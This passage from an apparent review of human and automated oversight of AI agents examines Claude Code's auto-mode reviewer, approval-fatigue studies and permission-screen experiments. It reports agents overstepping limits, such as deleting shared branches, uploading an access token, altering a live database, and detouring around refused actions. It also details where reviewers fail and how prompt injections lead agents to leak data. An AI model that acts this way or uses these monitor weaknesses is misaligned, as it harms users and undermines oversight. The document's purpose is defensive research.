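That kind of attention may do little for security. In Anthropic's February study, the most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it needed missing technical context or a correction (32 percent) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous command was not among the five reasons listed. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, compared with 34 percent who did so because it was about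 to run a risky or destructive command.

Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by taking more care elsewhere. These developers tended to review requests less closely and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also less careful, with 70 percent often approving some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

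Developers may also approve agents' code more readily as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviewing period, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so reviewers may have approved more because the code had improved.

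In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57.1 percent of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 16.7 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If that holds more widely, using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions won't by itself make someone better at supervising it.

Anthropic's two trends are compatible with both explanations. They are averages, so some experienced users may watch the agent closely and interrupt it while others auto-approve its actions and leave it alone. The users who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, and they may have differed from the others at the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the shift may reflect people moving away from the default setting.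 Auto-approval may also cause some interruptions, because a user who no longer sees permission requests can't redirect the agent by refusing one.

The measure also misses most of the ways users object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted in 4.5 percent of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent. A later correction is enough to deal with bad code, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger. When a turn passes without an interruption, the log also doesn't show whether the user was watching. Neither the surveys nor Anthropic's February study counted how many harmful actions agents attempted or what share of them users stopped, which researchers would need to know to separate skill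 from complacency.

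## Claude Code: replacing permission requests with an automated reviewer

Anthropic responded to these approval habits by having a second model make most of the decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, this automated reviewer checks an action before it runs and allows or blocks it. Users still get permission requests in some cases, but no longer for each command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the reasons for the automated reviewer. Users were approving 93 percent of permission requests. Those who tired of approving them could run the agent in a sandbox, which they had to reconfigure for each new capability, or turn the requests off with a setting called "dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic had also logged incidents with agents used by its own staff. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared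 server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic classes all three as overreach by an agent that was trying to help.

Many users had already stopped reviewing the agent's actions, so for them the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer was often no reviewer. In mid-2026, by Anthropic's count, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62 percent of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half had written standing rules that allowed some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

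### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for its Team plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). People who had chosen another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

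At first, enterprise customers and those who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. This ended on 28 September, according to Anthropic's release notes. Since then, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan unless a user or administrator has set a different mode. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Runs launched by a script, where nobody may be present to answer a request, also start in manual mode.

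In late October Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before doing the same for their organisations.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Most actions never reach the reviewer. The March design sorts actions into three tiers. For example, suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and tidy up the project.

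Claude first reads and searches the project's files. These actions are in the first tier, which needs no review and covers a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, plus whatever the user's standing rules allow. Claude then rewrites part of the program. Edits inside the project folder are in the second tier and also skip review, because users can inspect them afterwards and usually reverse them with version control. If Claude next tries to delete old branches from a shared server, the action goes to the reviewer. It belongs to the third tier, which covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, connected tools, changes outside the project and starting helper agents.

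The agent can therefore open a password file without review, but sending the password anywhere requires a command or a web request, which goes to the reviewer. Anthropic has since narrowed the exemption slightly. According to its current documentation, Claude Code asks the user before it first reads a file outside the project, and it sends edits of certain protected files to the reviewer even inside the project.

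When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broad standing permission rules it recognises, and it restores them when the session leaves that mode. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows nearly anything, because a Python program can delete files or contact a website. If such rules stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would run without review. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay active.

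A few commands are too destructive to leave to either tier. If Claude tries to wipe the disk or the user's home folder, fixed code detects the command and asks the user. Since September, Claude Code has refused the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't mislead the reviewer by claiming, for example, that the user already agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain prompt injections. If a prompt injection on a web page causes the agent to try to send passwords to a stranger, the reviewer sees the attempt and that the user didn't ask for it, without reading the page.

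The reviewer doesn't see the agent's commentary or the results of its actions. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic tested a reviewer that also read the commentary and results, but it was worse at recognising overreach. Another that saw only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The current version also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, where users keep standing instructions for Claude.

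A separate program scans incoming text for prompt injections and adds a warning to anything suspicious before the agent reads it. The agent still decides what to do with the text, but the reviewer can stop the action that follows.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. In the second, it looks at the action again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage is slower and costs more, so Claude Code uses it only when the first would block the action.

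### What counts as permission

The reviewer has to judge whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it would help with the user's goal. Under Anthropic's rules, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Such an approval normally covers one action. Sending code or secrets outside the organisation's trusted systems is in a stricter category that no message from the user can authorise. To do this, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

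Vague consent was also the reviewer's main weakness in March. In most of the mistakes that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that something the user had said authorised the action. Anthropic reported finding no rewording of the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) suggests one remedy in its title. It tests the reviewers in three coding agents, including Claude Code, on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches, each with a definite list of permitted targets.

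Users can also state limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until that person lifts the ban, even if Claude judges that the reason for it has passed. But the reviewer looks for the instruction in the transcript each time, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code removes the instruction when it shortens a long transcript. Anthropic recommends that anyone who needs a guarantee use a deny rule, which fixed code enforces.

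### What happens after a block

The agent normally keeps working after a block. Claude Code gives it a reason and tells it to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to permission requests, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the requested action. Users can't change these limits. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

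Telling an agent to look for another way creates the same ambiguity that troubled the Codex user, whose refusals seemed to lead the agent to take a detour. Salerno and colleagues suggested letting people refuse a whole approach. Anthropic briefly tried something similar in a version of Claude Code that told the agent a block covered the outcome as well as the exact command. Anthropic withdrew that message on 7 October and gave no reason in the release notes.

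Helper agents need separate checks because a helper gets its instructions from the main agent and would otherwise treat them as the user's own. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, the helper's actions as it works, and the whole job at the end. If something looks wrong then, the main agent still gets the results, but with a warning attached.

### The March error rates, worked through

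In March Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases of overreach. The reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions and missed 17 percent of the overreaching ones.

If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the reviewer would block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones (0.4 percent) and about 8 of the dangerous ones (83 percent), letting about 2 through. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes because harmless actions are so much more common. Those 40 mistakes are tolerable because a mistaken block usually only leads to a retry, but the 2 dangerous actions that get through could do far more harm.

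The same arithmetic shows why the reviewer has a second stage. The quick first stage on its own would block 8.5 percent of harmless actions, about 850 in this example, and catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage avoids about 800 of those mistaken blocks but lets about one more dangerous action through.

The 17 percent figure is uncertain because it represents about 9 misses in only 52 cases. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent, which in the example means that between 1 and 3 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through. The interval assumes that the 52 cases are typical, which is doubtful. They came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which tends to make results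 look better than they would on new cases.

In a third test, the reviewer missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data. That rate is more precise, but it applies only to artificial cases of one kind of harm.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The main argument for making auto mode the default is based on comparing it with human reviewers. Users' approval rate had risen to 97 percent by August. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless and the same users often rejected Claude's plans. Anthropic ran an experiment to find out what happens when a request should be refused.

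Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

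| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

A second check by people as inattentive as these testers has almost no benefit. Adding their refusals to the reviewer's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after more than 50 requests. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't fully explain the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to someone else's test machine.

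That last possibility is the most serious objection to the study. The students in Vance and colleagues' experiment knew what to refuse and had course credit at stake, and they did far better. A programmer protecting months of their own work may also do better than 13.6 percent. How much better is unknown, but the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved real actions without close review.

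The comparison also did not count harmless commands blocked by mistake, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in these sessions. The March rate of 0.4 percent suggests few, but it comes from an earlier version of the reviewer and a different set of actions.

### Real sessions and outside tests

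Anthropic responded to the objection about artificial projects by analyzing real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners let the company use their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

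These are shares of flagged sessions, which makes them hard to interpret. If each mode had 1,000 sessions, 5 seriously harmful, and the safety system flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.5 percent even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish the counts needed to rule this out. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from other users in skill or in the tasks they gave the agent.

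Anthropic paid outside firms for two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to strengthen the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic never saw some of those attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the test. Apollo had designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weak points, so the 7 percent isn't its miss rate in ordinary use.

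Trajectory Labs tested prompt injections, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. With the checks off, attacks on recent Claude models still succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test is weak evidence of what the reviewer adds. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for the newer ones might succeed more often.

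Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in August 2026 that he fully accepted that auto mode was better than constant permission requests. He also noted that the reviewer let through 11 percent of dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop every attack hidden in third-party software, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This approach, known as least privilege, limits the damage even when the reviewer is wrong.

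Outsiders can see which actions the reviewer blocks but can't examine it apart from the agent. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, had to test the reviewer inside Claude Code because, the paper explains, Anthropic has not released the reviewer's source code or offered it as a separate product.

### Who keeps control

Vonk (2026), a software developer who already used auto mode by choice, objected in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. Anthropic replies that users can change the setting. Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, and a keyboard shortcut switches back to manual approval. Users can also keep auto mode and write an "ask" rule for particular commands.

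The new default is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own advice. In March the company wrote that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped all checks but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. The August default applies to both groups. Anthropic bases its case for the default on the average user, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code).

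Auto mode also reduces consultation by encouraging Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions. Users can still get a plan before work begins, but by default they have to ask for it.

Employers can set limits for all their staff. An administrator can choose the starting mode, turn auto mode off or send rules to every machine, where they take effect at the next start or within about an hour, according to Anthropic. The rules differ in how firm they are:

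| Rule | Who or what applies it | What a developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule set by the organisation | Fixed code, before the reviewer | Nothing |
| Ask rule | Fixed code, which sends the question to a person | Approve or refuse each request |
| Hard deny | The reviewer | Leave auto mode or run the command personally |
| Soft deny | The reviewer | Ask for the exact action, or add a personal exception |

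An organisation that wants certainty needs fixed rules. Anthropic warns that an individual developer's exception can override a soft deny, even if it looks like company policy. But fixed rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way. The reviewer judges the command's effect and may catch what a fixed rule misses.

Administrators can also list trusted systems in ordinary sentences, which become part of the reviewer's instructions. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the servers already linked to it, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. It ignores such entries in a project's own settings files, because otherwise a stranger could share a project that marks their own server as trusted. If a company writes its own list of hard denies and forgets to include the defaults, it removes the built-in protection against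 sending out private data.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of interviews published by Anthropic, describes customers who kept some decisions for themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, used auto mode for all his coding but checked Claude's comments on colleagues' work before sending them. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a health technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checked each action himself when working on live systems, because he would be responsible for the result.

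The reviewer blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure doesn't separate blocks of dangerous actions from blocks of harmless ones. At the March error rates, most blocks would be mistakes unless more than about one in 200 actions were dangerous.

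## Three ways for non-programmers to supervise an agent, compared by experiment

Most people who answer Claude Code's permission requests are programmers, who can often tell what a command will do. Agents now also handle email, travel and shopping for people who can't read a command but understand what it means to spend $25 or delete a file. Standing rules look attractive for these users because one decision about spending, sending or deleting could cover every tool the agent uses.

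*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules written by users against two alternatives, having the user approve every action and letting a model decide which actions need the user's approval. The standing rules gave the weakest protection.

### One day with an assistant

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry through an online testing service, paid them $10 each and analysed the answers of 113. Each participant supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day. In the morning it sorted the inbox and calendar, in the afternoon it got its user to the airport, and in the evening it finished the trip plans. Eleven of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 airport ride, were necessary for these tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank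 transactions to help with the trip budget.

The three groups differed in how they made permission decisions:

- In the approve-everything group, 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- In the reviewer group, 44 people decided only on the actions that a model passed to them. The model let eight actions run and passed on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, it could not block anything itself.
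- In the rules group, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for the trip confirmation, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

Every permission request described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

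| | Approve everything | Reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approve-everything group (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewer group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

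The weaker protection brought no clear gain elsewhere. People with standing rules saw about seven fewer requests than the approve-everything group, but setting the rules took time, and the overall saving of about 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because people set the rules only once. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. The share was 94.1 percent in the approve-everything group and 96.9 percent in the reviewer group. In the rules group, "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 necessary actions.

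All three groups refused a larger share of unwanted actions than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The plain descriptions may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

### Why the rules blocked less

The 35 people in the rules group each set one rule for each of four categories. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision for later, 16 were "never" and 10 were "automatically". Sixteen people chose "ask" for all four categories.

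The assistant attempted seven overreaching actions with each of 35 people, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "automatically" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the users, who refused 66 and approved 133. Users had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that ran.

Choosing "ask" so often doesn't by itself explain the result, because the approve-everything group also had to decide on every case of overreach. That group approved 40 percent of them. If the rules group had approved its 199 requests at the same rate, about 80 would have run, plus the 15 automatic ones. The rules would then have blocked about 61 percent of overreach, slightly more than approving everything did. The shortfall arose because people in the rules group approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about. They also had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions:

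| Overreach action | Approve everything | Reviewer | Standing rules, if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
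| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of the gap may arise because the people most opposed to an action could set a "never" rule and so never receive a request for it. This can't explain the whole gap, because the approval rate in the rules group would still be 54 percent if all 46 actions that ran or stopped without a request counted as refusals. The smaller number of requests can't explain it either, because the reviewer group saw about as many and approved 46 percent of the overreach. People who had set rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions, but Yan did not collect their reasons. With groups this small, some of the gap may also be chance.

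It is also debatable whether approving overreach is a mistake. Someone who approves a lounge pass that the task didn't call for may want to use the lounge, in which case the permission request worked as intended. But participants' earlier answers suggest that this may not explain all the approvals. Before the simulated day, they had said what an assistant should do in eight similar situations. People in the rules group later approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for kinds of overreach to which they had answered "never". Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, for example that the insurance cost only $12. Others may have clicked without much thought.

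### Why people chose "ask"

The categories were broad, so a firm rule could block actions the user wanted or allow ones they didn't. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the lounge pass and the ride to the airport, and an "automatically" rule would have allowed both. Someone who wanted only one of them could sensibly choose "ask".

In the private information category, by contrast, both actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting the day's tasks. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know what the assistant would later try to read, so they may have been reluctant to rule everything out. People also hesitated when their preferences seemed clear. In 22 cases, a participant answered "automatically" to both examples in a category or "never" to both, but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them.

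Yan argues that designers shouldn't present "ask" as a cautious middle option, because it neither blocks an action nor settles whether the agent may take it. Before the user chooses a setting, the screen could show which actions would require approval. Software could also propose narrower rules based on what the user has approved, such as allowing messages to one person but asking about new recipients. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that reuses approvals within set limits, and 15 of 16 participants preferred it to the ordinary interface. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

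Narrower rules need software that can recognise what an action does. Yan built a program that uses a model to sort an agent's tools into categories by their descriptions, so that a rule about deletion applies to every tool that deletes. In a test on 120 tools, many chosen for being ambiguous or high-stakes, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11 percent, but the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. In the experiment, Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand, so standing rules might protect people less in real use.

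### Equal feelings of control

Participants reported high control under all three designs, and Yan found no reliable difference between the designs in ratings of control, effort, understanding, uncertainty or willingness to use the system. The rules group did not feel less in control, even though more overreach went ahead. Maes had wanted users at least to feel in control, but in this experiment that feeling did not indicate better protection. A satisfaction survey would have given a company no reason to choose one of these designs over another for its permission screen.

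People may also fail to notice their attention slipping. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 people about their everyday use of AI. The participants could describe having supervised it less closely, but often hadn't realised this at the time.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The bank account and private messages in Yan's experiment were imaginary, and people might refuse more often if the money were theirs. Participants took only about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for approval fatigue to develop, so people might refuse less often after months of use. The assistant followed one script, so another set of tasks could produce different results.

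Yan worked alone, without an institution or outside sponsor. Yan registered the main analyses in advance, along with predictions that standing rules would save time and match people's earlier preferences better than the reviewer did. Neither prediction held up. The explanation based on "ask" rules and later approvals came from exploratory analysis done after the data were collected.

The software first assigned people to the groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was too small. These later recruits could have differed from the rest, so Yan repeated the main analysis with only the people who had been randomly assigned. The rules group shrank to 16 people, but it still blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the approve-everything group and 19.0 points less than the reviewer group. The late recruitment therefore doesn't seem to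 have caused the result.

The reviewer group's result depends heavily on the fact that the reviewer could only flag actions, not block them. Its model flagged every case of overreach, but users approved 46 percent of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, no overreach would have run, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 necessary actions, including the airport ride. A real reviewer would also miss some cases, as Claude Code's does. The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't show whether a model or a person judges better.

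In a study with 48 participants, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not help people as much in stopping those that did occur. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised when their judgement was needed. A permission request is supposed to mark such a moment, but it can still leave out information the person needs.

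### A harmless step that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the company's external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection, which leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

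If the user approves the request, the auditor gets the detailed data that the user wanted to withhold. The user can't see this from the request alone, because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a person can recognise only by connecting the proposed action to earlier steps. Sending the file to a stranger would be a local violation, because the recipient's name alone would reveal the problem.

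A standing rule that allows messages to the auditor would let this file through, even if fixed code enforced it perfectly. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't help either if it showed only the file name and the recipient.

Hossain and colleagues built a screen that makes the connection for the user. A separate program records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the program attaches a history of everything the agent read to make it. A summary based on raw invoice rows therefore keeps those rows in its history, even if the agent renames or copies the summary. This approach is deliberately cautious, because some of what the agent read may not have ended up in the file.

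When the agent asks to send report.csv, the screen shows the user's original restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would transfer it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events that support this. The user still has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction, because the screen doesn't show that.

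### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
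| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the plain log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the screen that organised the same facts around the consequence. After statistical adjustment, the second difference was 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. That screen may therefore be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided somewhat faster with it.

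The new screen also gave no visible help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the new screen and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't convey a chain that passes through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than a typical user would see. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and people approved at the same rates as in the experiment. With the short description, they would let through between 5 and 6 unsafe actions and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would let through 2 or 3 and refuse about 140. The consequence screen would therefore stop 3 more unsafe actions, but people would mistakenly refuse nearly 60 more legitimate ones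 and, at the median times, spend almost five more hours reading. This would be worthwhile for payments or confidential files, but not for every calendar entry. People who rarely see an unsafe request may also become less attentive, which would reduce the benefit.

The recording program can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In 120 runs containing attacks, blocking reduced the number with an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. These figures assume the program sees everything the agent does. When part of the record was missing, the share of cumulative violations it detected fell from 86 to 64 percent. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the program decide clear cases and asking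 people about those where it lacks evidence, while stating openly what is missing.

A well-organised summary can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, users' confidence was slightly better calibrated with the consequence screen than with the log. However, nobody saw a wrong summary, so whether users would catch one remains untested.

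The source of the summary matters too. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a food order, but the cart in the browser contained only two. A screen that repeated the agent's account would have included the same error.

### When to ask

Users soon tire of an agent that asks before every step, but one that asks only at the end may have built an hour's work on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the best times in between for an agent to ask. They studied checks on whether the agent had done the task correctly, rather than whether it had permission.

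The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked checking the agent's work only at the end, but one would rather have done the task without an agent than check every step. When something went wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Its inputs are the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time needed to check the work, search for an error and have the agent redo its work. Errors compound, so an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes ten steps without an error only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The model works backwards from the final step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total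 time.

If an agent makes an error at step 2 of a ten-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, from 2 to 10. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only four, from 2 to 5, before continuing. If the error is at step 9, the agent has to redo two steps in either case, so the earlier check mainly adds time, though it does shorten the search for the error.

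Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the scheduled times, 13.5 percent less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The benefit depended on where the error was, as the ten-step example would suggest. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late. Still, 39 of the 48 participants preferred having the extra checks.

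People's sense of when to check did not always match the agent's reliability. Many considered shopping a trivial task that needed few checks, but the agent often got it wrong, so the model scheduled more. The extra checks might annoy users who don't know why they keep being interrupted.

Better agents need fewer checks under this model. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70 percent of steps right, but only one, at the end, when the agent got 99 percent right. The experiment's assumed step accuracies, between 87.5 and 93 percent, were based on agents from 2025, so the time saved by checking midway should shrink as agents improve.

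The model also assumes that anyone who checks a wrong step will notice the error. In the researchers' own preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. Participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues approved many actions they had reason to refuse. A missed error has worse consequences than the model accounts for, because the user then treats all the earlier steps as correct.

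The calculation also considers only time. This works for a shopping cart, where the agent can remove the wrong item and try again, but trying again can't retrieve an email sent to the wrong recipient. The check has to come before actions like that, even if the agent almost never makes a mistake. Zhou and colleagues propose adding other factors to the model, such as money and risk, and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

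## Permission systems proposed by researchers and those in commercial agents

Designers can combine permission requests, standing rules and automated reviewers in many ways. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposals, drawn from 20 papers and one open-source program, with five commercial agents. It includes only proposals that let users of the same product have different policies. A single policy for everyone might let an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would be too strict for a customer of a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants the details sent.

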